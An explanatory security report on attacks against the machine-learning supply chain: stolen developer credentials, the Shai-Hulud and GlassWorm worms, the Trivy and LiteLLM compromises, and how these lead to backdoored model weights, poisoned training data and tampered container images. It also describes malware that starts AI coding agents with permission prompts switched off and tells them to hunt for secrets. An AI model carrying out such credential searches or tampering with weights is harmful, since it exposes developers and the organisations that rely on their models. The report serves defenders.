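# How compromised developer tools lead to poisoned models, subverted training runs and poisoned container images

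## What is attacked, and what do the four terms mean?

The machine-learning (ML) supply chain consists of everything that goes into a machine-learning system, together with the services that store, build and deliver those parts. Some parts are ordinary software, such as source code and the packages of other people's code that a program imports. Others are specific to machine learning, such as training data and the weights a model learns from that data. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers share much of this material publicly. The company Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets on its sharing site, the Hub.

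A supply-chain attack changes one of these parts before it reaches its users, who then install the attacker's version through the usual channel. The attacker needs write access to wherever the part is stored, which a stolen password or access token can provide. Developers' computers and build systems hold many of these credentials, so an attacker who compromises a developer's tool can steal them and use them to tamper with a model.

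Much academic work on attacking AI deals with mathematical methods, such as computing inputs that a model will misread. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attacking a model through the systems around it is often more practical for an intruder who already has access to them. The intruder's aims also widen from moving through a network and copying data to include controlling the model's outputs.

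This report covers four kinds of attack: development-tool compromise, model-repository poisoning, cloud training attacks and container-registry poisoning. Each is named after the place where the attacker strikes.

### One model, from laptop to running service

Suppose a company takes an open language model, trains it further on its own customer-support conversations, and lets customers use the result through a chat window on its website.

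The work starts on a developer's laptop, which holds a copy of the code, an editor with extensions, dozens of packages and perhaps a coding agent. Nearly every program the developer runs there can change any of the project's files, just as the developer can, because a program normally gets the rights of the person who started it.

The laptop also holds credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or program, and a plain token generally works for a thief as well as for its owner. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token lets its holder download whatever the owner can read, including private repositories. A write token also lets its holder change every repository the owner can write to, including an organisation's, so one developer's token may be enough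 to replace a model that a whole company publishes. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picks, such as a single model, and Hugging Face recommends this type for production because a leak does less damage. Since July 2026, owners can also start from preset scopes ranging from Read-Only to Full Access (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026).

The developer pushes code from the laptop to a source repository on a service such as GitHub. The repository stores the code and its history, and usually the file of instructions for the build pipeline. Team members with write permission can change the repository, and so can automated programs that hold a token with that permission.

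The build pipeline, which engineers usually call CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. It needs credentials for every place it publishes to, and it often stores them as secrets. Anyone who can change its instructions, or insert code into a step it runs, may be able to use those credentials. Smith and Ingram cite misconfigurations in the GitHub pipeline of TensorFlow, a widely used ML framework, that would have let an attacker compromise build machines, create malicious releases and steal a GitHub access token. A pipeline can now access the Hub without a stored token by proving its identity at the start of each run and receiving a token that soon expires.

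The code depends on packages, which come from a package registry, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. The registry stores released versions, and a package's maintainers can add new ones by hand or through their own pipeline. Anyone can also register an unused name. In late 2022 an attacker registered "torchtriton" on PyPI, the name of a component that PyTorch, another ML framework, kept in its own separate index. Python's installer installed the copy on PyPI instead, as Smith and Ingram recount, and the false package sent off usernames, environment variables and files from the user's home directory. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep credentials in them.

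The pipeline then puts the training script and its packages into a container image, which is a file system containing a program and everything it needs to run. It pushes the image to a container registry. People and pipelines with push rights can write to the registry, and the machines that train and serve the model pull images from it.

An image in a registry can be identified by a tag or a digest. A tag is a movable name for a version, such as "latest". Several tags can point to one image, as Debian's "bookworm" and "latest" do in the Docker manual that Arch Linux hosts. Somebody with push rights can also move a tag to different content, so a machine that pulls by tag gets whatever was last put under that name. A digest is a cryptographic hash, a long string that a computer calculates from the content. According to Docker's *Image digests*, even a small change in the image produces a completely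 different digest, so a machine that pulls by digest gets the same image every time. Where a tag serves several types of processor, it points to a list of images, and the list and each image on it have their own digests. A digest does not guarantee that the image was clean when somebody first recorded the digest.

The training job runs on machines that the company rents from a cloud provider. These machines pull the container image, read the base model and the support conversations from cloud storage, and write checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) back to storage during the run. Administrators can write to that storage, and usually so can some of the developers and the account that runs the job. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) warns that anyone with write access to the data could alter it subtly, and that a compromised Python package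 could do the same silently. Someone could also bias the model without editing any documents by changing the proportions of the training mix, which in the paper's example are 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums.

When the run ends, the team uploads the finished model to a model repository, such as one on the Hub. The owner, members of the owning organisation with write access, and anyone who holds a suitable token belonging to one of them can change it. The Coalition for Secure AI says that different teams typically handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model is kept in separate storage between these stages. If the permissions on that storage are loose, a malicious insider could alter the weights, and every downstream application would inherit the change.

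The last stage is deployment, where a serving program loads the model and answers requests. vLLM, an open-source serving program, reads the configuration, the tokenizer and the weights from the Hub or from a local directory. The company's operators decide what runs, but if their servers fetch the newest version of the model at each start, anyone who can write to the model repository can also change the model that the live service runs.

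### What a published model contains

A model repository looks like a folder with a version history. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) lists the typical contents: a description for human readers, a few small configuration and tokenizer files, the weights (split across several files if the model is large) and sometimes Python code.

The weights are named arrays of numbers. The names are only conventions, and the weights do nothing until code interprets them. The configuration file holds settings such as the number of layers, but it does not fully define the computation. The tokenizer files determine how text becomes the numbers the model works on and how the model's output becomes text again.

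Loading code rebuilds a model's design so that its weights can be used. For common designs, this code comes with a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, and the repository needs none of its own. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain that a developer who invents something new, such as a way of encoding word positions, has to publish Python code along with the weights, or every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. They analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five sharing platforms. In Transformers, the code runs when the user loads the model with the setting `trust_remote_code` switched on, and it has the same rights as any other Python program on that computer.

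In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code even with the setting switched off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Weight files in Python's older pickle format can also run code while a program reads them. The vLLM project recommends the newer safetensors format, which holds only the numbers and their names and so cannot run code this way.

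An attacker who tampers with a published model can target either the computer that loads it or the model's behaviour. Changed loading code can act like any other malware on that computer, for example by stealing credentials. Changed weights can make the model worse in general or give it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### The four attacks

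*Development-tool compromise* means taking over software that developers or their build systems run, such as packages, editor extensions, scanners or coding agents. The attacker can then access whatever that software can, which often includes credentials on a developer's laptop or in a build pipeline.

*Model-repository poisoning* means placing a tampered model, or tampered files distributed with it, where others download models. Siddiq and colleagues describe a "malicious fork", which an attacker can create without a stolen credential by copying a harmless model, adding hostile code and publishing it from their own account as an improved version. They also describe the hijacking of a trusted maintainer's account. Hijacking is more dangerous because the tampered version appears under the name, badge and download count that users already rely on, and users are more willing to enable `trust_remote_code`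 for a source they know.

A *cloud training attack* changes the data, code, settings or checkpoints of a training run through access to the cloud account or cluster that runs it. The rightful owner then publishes the resulting model through the proper process, but it is not the model they meant to train.

*Container-registry poisoning* means replacing a container image in a registry so that systems that pull it run the attacker's version. Attackers usually push a new image under an existing tag. An image may contain a model, so this attack can deliver poisoned weights as well as hostile code.

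All four terms appear in the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF), a catalogue of 240 attack techniques. Kai Aizen and Avraham Shemesh, the founders of a small independent research group, created it, according to AATMF's *About · the framework & the group*. AATMF's *Infrastructure & Human* lists the four under tactic T13, "AI Supply Chain & Artifact Trust", and gives each a risk score. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, is the better-known catalogue. It categorises attacks differently, and some of its entries match the four terms only loosely.

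| Attack | AATMF score | Nearest entry in MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Development-tool compromise | 240 | AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Model-repository poisoning | 255 | AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models |
| Cloud training attack | 230 | AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise (loose match) |
| Container-registry poisoning | 235 | AML.T0010.004, Container Registry |

The scores are one framework's own ratings. Nobody obtained them by counting attacks. AATMF's *Volume I* gives the formula:

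Risk = (L × I × E) / 6 × (D / 6) × R × C

Here L is likelihood, I is impact, E is ease of exploitation, D is difficulty of detection and R is difficulty of recovery. An assessor rates each from 1 to 5 by judgement. C is a cost factor between 0.5 and 2. With every factor at its maximum, the result is about 174, so the formula cannot have produced any of the four scores. The scores show that the framework's makers consider all four attacks serious and rank model repositories highest, but a gap of 10 or 20 points between two scores means very little.

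The MITRE ATLAS entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers attackers who gain initial access to a system through its hardware, data, AI software or model. Its sub-entry *Container Registry* describes an attacker who overwrites an existing image name or tag. Users and automated pipelines may then pull the altered image. *Publish Poisoned Models* covers both entirely new models and poisoned variants of existing ones. ATLAS has no risk scores. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, also shows how strong the evidence is for each technique. It labels *AI Supply Chain Compromise* "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents, and gives *Container Registry* the lower label "demonstrated".

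Anyone looking up these identifiers should use MITRE's names. The comparison table in AATMF's *Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework* lists AML.T0058 as "RAG Poisoning", but in ATLAS that is the name of AML.T0070, which concerns malicious text in the documents that a system looks up while it answers. The table also lists AML.T0010 under its older name, "ML Supply Chain Compromise".

### How the attacks join into a chain

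MITRE's entry on supply-chain compromise adds that an attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to carry an attack through, which credentials can supply. Suppose the developer in the example above installs a malicious editor extension on a laptop that holds a write token for the company's repositories on the Hub. The extension copies the token, and the attacker uses it to add hostile loading code to the company's model. The company's servers, which accept code included with the model, fetch the new version at their next restart. The hostile code then runs on the servers, where it may find a cloud key that can write to the training data or to the container registry. At each step, the service receives a valid credential and a request that the credential permits.

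Siddiq and colleagues describe how users rely on the platform's reputation and default settings, platforms rely on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to verify and isolate what they upload. As a result, nobody has an obvious reason to check. A chain forms when a credential found in one place gives write access to another place that others trust. If the developer's token had been read-only, the thief could have used it to copy the company's private models but not to change what the servers load.

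## How do attackers get credentials from developers' tools?

Once an attacker's code runs on a developer's computer, stealing credentials is easy, because most tools keep them in ordinary files at standard locations. According to Datadog Security Labs, the files that the Shai-Hulud malware reads include credential files for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, SSH keys (which open remote servers), package-registry settings, Docker and Kubernetes logins, and the configuration of AI coding tools. The malware also retrieves the token that GitHub's command-line program has stored. It runs with the developer's own permissions, so it doesn't need to break any protection.

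The harder part is getting code to run on a developer's machine, or in a build pipeline that holds similar credentials. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* explains that attackers make the effort because a developer often has access to source code, cloud platforms, build pipelines and package registries all at once, so one infected workstation can lead attackers to thousands of other organisations. Attackers get in through packages, build pipelines, AI coding tools, editor extensions and remote-access malware, and a single incident often combines several of these.

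### Packages that run code

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets a package include scripts that run automatically before or after installation. Honest packages use them to compile components or download extra files. Python packages can also run code during installation, and a package in either language runs code when a program imports it. One package usually brings in many others that it depends on, so a developer may never have heard of the package that contains the malicious script.

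StepSecurity, a company that monitors build pipelines and packages, found the same malicious script in four npm packages used for developing SAP business software. The script ran before installation and started an 11.6-megabyte credential stealer. StepSecurity detected the attack within minutes of the first malicious release, but such a script runs as soon as somebody installs the package. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that an earlier wave of the malware hit PyTorch Lightning, a Python package for training models.

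### Build pipelines that run outsiders' code

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, who submit them as pull requests. A project's pipeline often tests these changes automatically, which means running a stranger's code. This is safe only if the test run cannot access the project's secrets or alter anything that a more privileged run will use later.

In May 2026, an attacker exploited a mistake in how TanStack, a collection of popular JavaScript packages, tested pull requests. According to Akamai, the attacker's pull request started a test run that could write to the project's cache, a store of files that the pipeline reuses to save time, and the attacker's code put tampered files there. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change, and the normal release process loaded the tampered cache and ran the attacker's code.

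TanStack's pipeline stored no npm token, because it used the same kind of identity check that the Hub offers. Instead, the malware took the proof of identity from the build machine's memory and exchanged it for a publishing credential. Short-lived credentials leave less for an attacker to find on disk, but they do not protect a pipeline that is already running the attacker's code.

The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, according to VentureBeat. Within 48 hours, the security company Mend had counted 403 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI. Semgrep reports more than 400 packages, but it may have counted versions, since its figure is closer to Mend's count of those. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) reports that the affected packages included some from the AI company Mistral AI. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is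 Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

A pipeline can also leak its secrets through a tool its owners chose to run. According to Likhith (2026), TeamPCP compromised the security scanner Trivy in March 2026, stole npm tokens from pipelines that used it, and published malicious versions of the packages those tokens gave access to. The attack on LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, also began with the compromise of Trivy.

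### AI coding tools

AI coding tools add to the credentials on a developer's machine. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an AI model to other services. MCP settings files can contain tokens for a database, a source repository or a cloud account. A coding agent can also read files and run commands on the developer's behalf, so malware can start the agent and tell it to search for credentials.

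In an attack that researchers call s1ngularity, attackers compromised Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects. They obtained the Nx team's npm publishing token through a flaw in an automated workflow that handled pull requests, and used it to publish malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025.

The installation script in those versions collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and a plain-English instruction to find files that might hold secrets. An ordinary credential stealer searches places its author listed in advance, but an AI tool can also pick out likely files by their names or locations.

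The script then uploaded what it had found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. Over the following days, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

Later malware also uses coding tools to stay on a machine. Walton describes how the May 2026 wave added instructions to Claude Code and the editor VS Code that restarted the malware. VentureBeat notes that the files containing these instructions are in the developer's project folder, outside the folder for installed packages, so uninstalling the malicious package does not remove them.

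### How the Shai-Hulud worm spreads

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, does this with stolen publishing tokens:

1. A developer or a build pipeline installs a poisoned package, and the malware inside it runs.
2. The malware collects credentials, including any token that can publish packages.
3. It looks up which other packages that token can publish.
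4. It adds a copy of itself to each of those packages and publishes the result as a new version.
5. People who use those packages install the new version, and the malware steals their tokens in turn.

The worm's growth rate depends on how many packages each token covers, how many machines install each poisoned version before the registry removes it, and how many of those machines hold publishing tokens. Suppose a token covers 5 packages, 40 machines install each one, and 1 machine in 50 holds a publishing token. Each stolen token leads to 5 × 40 ÷ 50 = 4 more, so a single token leads to 64 in the third round if no victim appears twice. If the registry removes each version after 5 installations, each token leads to an average of 5 × 5 ÷ 50 = 0.5 more, and the worm dies out.

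Koi, a company that studies malicious software extensions, puts the first wave at more than 100 packages. The worm returned in May 2026 in the TanStack attack. A variant called ChainDrop followed in August, after attackers took over GitHub accounts connected to popular packages such as Keyv and Cacheable. The security company Aikido counted more than 1,300 infected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found an older version of the malware in four new npm releases, 111 days after that version last appeared. The waves share a name because their code and methods are similar, but different people may have run them.

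### The Tensorlake package

On 8 October 2026 the worm reached the npm package of Tensorlake, a company that provides cloud services and isolated environments for running code. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes the attack, drawing on analyses by the security companies Socket and StepSecurity. Somebody using a maintainer's name added malicious files to the main branch of Tensorlake's source repository at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. A day later the project's own release process published them as version 0.5.144.

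The malware looked for npm, GitHub, Amazon and Kubernetes credentials, and for the contents of HashiCorp Vault, a program companies use to store secrets. It also took the configuration and MCP files of Claude and of the AI-assisted editors Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed.

Socket found that the worm creates provenance attestations for the packages it republishes. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which pipeline built a file and from what source. The worm produces these with Sigstore, a public signing system, and Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, calls them cryptographically valid. Akamai reports that the malicious packages in the TanStack attack also passed the provenance check, because TanStack's real release process had built them. A valid attestation can rule out a package that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen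 token, but not malicious code that entered the source or the pipeline before the build.

The Tensorlake malware also reacts when the victim revokes a stolen GitHub token. A background program repeatedly checks the token and runs more of the attacker's code if the token stops working. The Hacker News says this code is "likely" destructive, while Cross says it deletes the user's home directory. VentureBeat cites an analysis by the security company Wiz that found the same kind of deletion in the May wave. Victims should normally revoke a stolen token first, but here Cross advises disconnecting the machine from the network and stopping the background program before revoking the token.

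### Editor extensions and GlassWorm

Extensions add features such as colour themes, formatting tools and AI assistants to a code editor. They can usually read the same files and start the same programs as the editor. Many editors update extensions automatically, so an attacker who obtains an extension author's publishing token can send malicious code to people who installed the extension long before the attack.

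GlassWorm spread through Open VSX, a marketplace for extensions to VS Code and related editors. Attackers compromised seven extensions on 17 October 2025, and ten extensions were still distributing malware two days later, according to Truesec's *GlassWorm*. The malware stole npm, GitHub and Git credentials and looked for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Koi, which discovered GlassWorm, called it a self-spreading worm. The Open VSX team disagreed. In *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, Barbero (2025) accepts that the stolen credentials could extend the attackers' reach but says that the malware did not spread on its own. Barbero also says that bots and the attackers inflated the widely repeated figure of 35,800 downloads. Open VSX has an interest in making the incident look small, but it can see the publishing and download records. Outsiders cannot reliably work out the number of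 victims from the download count.

The theft still had effects after Open VSX declared the incident closed. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) reports that from 8 March 2026 attackers took over hundreds of GitHub accounts and put identical malware into hundreds of Python repositories. CrowdStrike counts more than 300 poisoned repositories. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers used tokens that GlassWorm had stolen, and their targets included machine-learning research code. Anyone who installed a package from one of these repositories, or downloaded the code and ran it, also ran the malware.

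### Remote-access malware on developers' machines

A credential stealer can finish within seconds, but some malware stays on the computer and gives the attacker continuing control of it. The attacker can then wait for the developer to log in to something valuable, or work from the developer's own machine, where the activity looks more normal. GlassWorm installs malware of this kind, which CrowdStrike calls GlasswormRAT. The wider GlassWorm campaign affected Windows, macOS and Linux.

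Quasar Linux (QLNX), which the security company Trend Micro described in 2026, is a similar remote-access program for Linux. It collects the credentials that developers use for package registries, source repositories and cloud services.

On 26 May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, shut down all four channels that GlassWorm's operators used to control infected machines. But the credentials that the operators had already copied remained usable until their owners or the services revoked them.

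### The OVHcloud command-line tool

An attack in October 2026 may show how long such a credential can remain useful. Customers of OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, manage their services with a command-line tool that they can download from GitHub. *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 19 October an attacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the files for five existing versions of the tool with malware. The malicious files were available for 94 minutes, from 12:47 to 14:21 UTC.

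The attacker swapped the tool's release files directly on GitHub, without changing its source code or using OVHcloud's build pipeline, so the pipeline's tests never ran on the replacements. Anyone with the right permission could do this because OVHcloud had not switched on the GitHub setting that prevents changes to a release after publication. People who built the tool from source or used its Docker image were safe.

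A customer noticed the change because the replacement file didn't match the hash they had recorded in their own pipeline (Bisi, 2026, *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise*). A checksum on the download page offers less protection, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too. OVHcloud's chief executive said that no other repository was affected (Targett, 2026, *OVHCloud repository hacked*).

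OpenSourceMalware, a community project that analyses such attacks, found that the developer's account had been compromised since March. Somebody had rewritten the history of several of the account's personal repositories and added hidden code that used a cryptocurrency wallet linked to GlassWorm. The date and method fit the attacks on Python repositories that month, but the analysts say the connection between the March compromise and the October attack is their own inference.

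What the malware stole is also uncertain. Bisi writes that it looked for credentials belonging to editors, AI coding tools, cloud programs and Kubernetes. OpenSourceMalware could not check this, because OVHcloud deleted the files before anyone saved a copy.

### Credentials that developers publish by mistake

Attackers can sometimes find credentials without running malware, because developers accidentally publish them. Barbero says attackers published some of the GlassWorm extensions using Open VSX publishing tokens that developers had left in public repositories. According to Rescana, Wiz found more than 550 secrets in the Microsoft and Open VSX extension marketplaces, and some gave access to projects with up to 150,000 downloads.

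GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub and publishes the broadest regular count of leaked secrets. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, it reports about 29 million new secrets during 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked credentials for AI services. The figures do not show whether the credentials still worked or whether attackers used them. In November 2025, Wiz looked at the companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list and confirmed leaked secrets on GitHub for 65% of them.

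### What each credential opens

A thief's next step depends on which credentials the developer's tools held and what those credentials permit. The table shows what each type can give access to if its scope is broad enough. Kubernetes, in the last row, runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster.

| Credential | Where thieves may find it | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Source-hosting token, such as GitHub's | Stored Git and GitHub logins | Private code, the main branch, pipeline instructions and files on release pages |
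| Package-publishing token, for npm or PyPI | Package-manager settings, or a pipeline's memory | New versions of every package the token covers, and through them the machines that install those versions |
| Model-repository token, such as Hugging Face's | Environment variables and settings files | With read access, private models and data; with write access, published weights, configuration and loading code |
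| Container-registry login | Docker's configuration file | Private images; with push rights, the image behind an existing tag |
| Cloud key | The cloud provider's credential files, or environment variables | Training data, checkpoints, stored secrets and rented machines |
| Cluster credential, for Kubernetes | The user's Kubernetes settings, or a file inside a running container | Training and serving jobs, and the secrets that the cluster supplies to them |

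An attacker with a source-hosting token that has write access can also get the build pipeline's credentials, since the pipeline's instructions are usually in the repository. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes how attackers did this in November 2026 with a large group of hijacked GitHub accounts. They added a script to the main branches of many projects and waited for the pipelines to run it and send out their secrets. They then quickly removed the script, so an owner who looks only at the current code would find nothing wrong.

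Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes a similar campaign in October that also searched source code and its history for cloud and AI credentials. A key deleted from the latest version of a file remains in the history, where anyone who can read the repository can find it. An attacker with even a read-only source-hosting token can therefore obtain a cloud key that lets them change a training run.

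## What did the LiteLLM attacks of 2026 look like from start to finish?

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's programs and the AI models they use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers issue separate keys and have different interfaces. A developer who uses LiteLLM writes to one interface, and the gateway passes each request to the chosen provider with the right key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls it the most popular open-source gateway for language models. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* put its downloads at 95 million in the month before the first attack.

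To do this, the gateway must hold the company's keys to all those providers. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) describes it as a natural place for keys and other secrets to accumulate. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many teams run LiteLLM on their own servers, where it also manages budgets and keeps logs. A thief who gets into one such server can find keys that would otherwise take several break-ins to collect, and each key lets its holder run expensive models at the owner's expense. Developers also install the LiteLLM package on laptops and in build pipelines, so a poisoned release can reach the credentials there too.

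Attackers released poisoned versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. In March they got in through another company's security scanner, and in October through a key that LiteLLM's staff had published by accident.

### March: the Trivy scanner

Trivy is a free scanner that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security maintains it, and many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines.

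Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February. Trivy's developers had misconfigured their pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, and the attackers exploited the mistake to steal a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials (issued new ones and revoked the old), but the rotation was incomplete and the attackers kept some of their access.

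There are two explanations of how the attackers kept their access. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at once, and the rotation took a few days. During that time, an attacker with one working token could have used it to copy the new secrets. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* says it is highly likely that the attackers reused the token from February, and raises the possibility that nobody had ever revoked it.

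At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers changed trivy-action and setup-trivy, two ready-made steps that other projects insert into their pipelines, usually by naming a version tag. Tags in a source repository can be moved, just as image tags can. The attackers pointed the existing tags at malicious code, so pipelines that had used Trivy safely for months ran that code without any change to their own files. The attackers also used aqua-bot, an account that Aqua had set up for automated tasks, to make Trivy's release system publish a malicious version of the scanner, numbered 0.69.4.

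The attackers moved nearly all of the version tags in trivy-action, so nearly every project that selected the action by version tag was exposed. Sources differ slightly on the number. Aqua's summary and the vulnerability record list 76 of the 77 tags in trivy-action and all 7 in setup-trivy. A technical passage in Aqua's report lists 75 for trivy-action, and Boost Security counted 75 of 76.

The altered components ran the malicious code before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected. On GitHub's build machines, the malware read the pipeline's secrets from memory. On a project's own build machines, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud, Kubernetes, Docker and other credentials. If a developer ran the malicious scanner on their own computer, it also installed a persistent program that could fetch more code.

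According to its own timeline, Aqua contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC the same day, but its list of exposure times shows that some malicious components stayed available longer. The table gives those times, along with the exposure period for images on Docker Hub, Docker's public container registry, from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

| Trivy component | Exposed from (UTC) | Exposed until (UTC) | Length |
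|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, version 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, 21:42 | 3 h 20 min |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 19 March, 21:44 | 4 h 1 min |
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | 20 March, 05:40 | 11 h 57 min |
| Docker Hub images | 19 March, 18:24 | 23 March, 01:36 | 3 days 7 h |

The period for the images is so long because the attackers came back. At about 16:00 UTC on 22 March, they published two more malicious images on Docker Hub, tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. Docker's warning also covers the tag "latest", which many users pull without naming a version. Later that evening, they made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attackers had regained access after its first attempt to shut them out.

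The malware contained a comment naming it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Researchers also blame TeamPCP for the TanStack attack in May. Aqua says the group is known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems, including Kubernetes clusters and the dashboards of Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. The group had previously deployed ransomware, stolen data and mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Aqua acknowledges that anyone can write a name in a comment, but the methods and targets also resembled the group's earlier work.

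### March: LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the compromised scanner exposed an API token, which the attackers used to publish malware as new versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the company's investigation was still open, says only that the company believes the compromise came from Trivy. The campaign had reached npm and the security company Checkmarx before LiteLLM, according to Datadog Security Labs, and on 27 March it reached the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone-services company.

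The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, less than five days after they poisoned Trivy, and then uploaded version 1.82.8. They sent both directly to PyPI, so the malicious code never passed through LiteLLM's source repository or release process.

In version 1.82.7 the malware was part of the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python reads whenever it starts. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) points out that this version ran its malware even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

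A programming mistake exposed the malware. It started copies of itself in an endless loop until the computer crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, confirmed it with help from the AI model Claude, which found the malicious file in a fresh download inside an isolated container.

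PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package, which blocks installation, about 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM estimated "about 40 minutes" in its notice, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives roughly three hours. PyPI's figure is the best because PyPI holds the records of both the upload and the quarantine. LiteLLM warned that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC might be affected, which is a safer rule than its 40-minute estimate.

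During those two and a half hours, users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used this number to estimate what share of installations accept whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so 152 minutes would normally bring about 258,000. The malicious downloads come to 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%. The estimate assumes that traffic was average during the attack. One pipeline can download the same package many times a day, so the number of affected organisations must be much smaller than the number of downloads.

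People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build process fixes the exact version of each package, and nobody had updated it to use the new releases. A company that built its own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have included the malware in that image.

The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with access to LiteLLM's repositories. Proulx reports that they used it to close the public discussion where users were warning each other, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories and make 70 private ones public. LiteLLM checked its main code afterwards and found no malicious changes.

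### What happened to the credentials stolen in March

The thieves quickly began using the credentials they had collected. Williams cites the security company Wiz, which saw attackers test stolen secrets and explore the accounts behind them within as little as 24 hours. The activity involved Amazon's cloud, GitHub workflows and ECS Exec, an Amazon feature for running commands inside a live container. An intruder with that access can do more than read stored files, but Wiz describes exploration and does not mention changes to what the containers did.

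TeamPCP later extorted some of the businesses it had compromised, according to a July FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). The claim covers the whole TeamPCP campaign, so some of those businesses may never have installed LiteLLM.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, rounds this up to "more than 2,500" and adds that the releases may have exposed hundreds of thousands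 of build pipelines.

These numbers measure exposure. A company's domain can appear in the archive because of one password on one employee's laptop, and that password may have been old or given access to very little. The archive does show that the malware worked on a large scale and that the thieves kept what they stole.

On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Perth with a total of 14 offences. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that police consider both to be "principal participants" in TeamPCP who received payment in cryptocurrency. The charges include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

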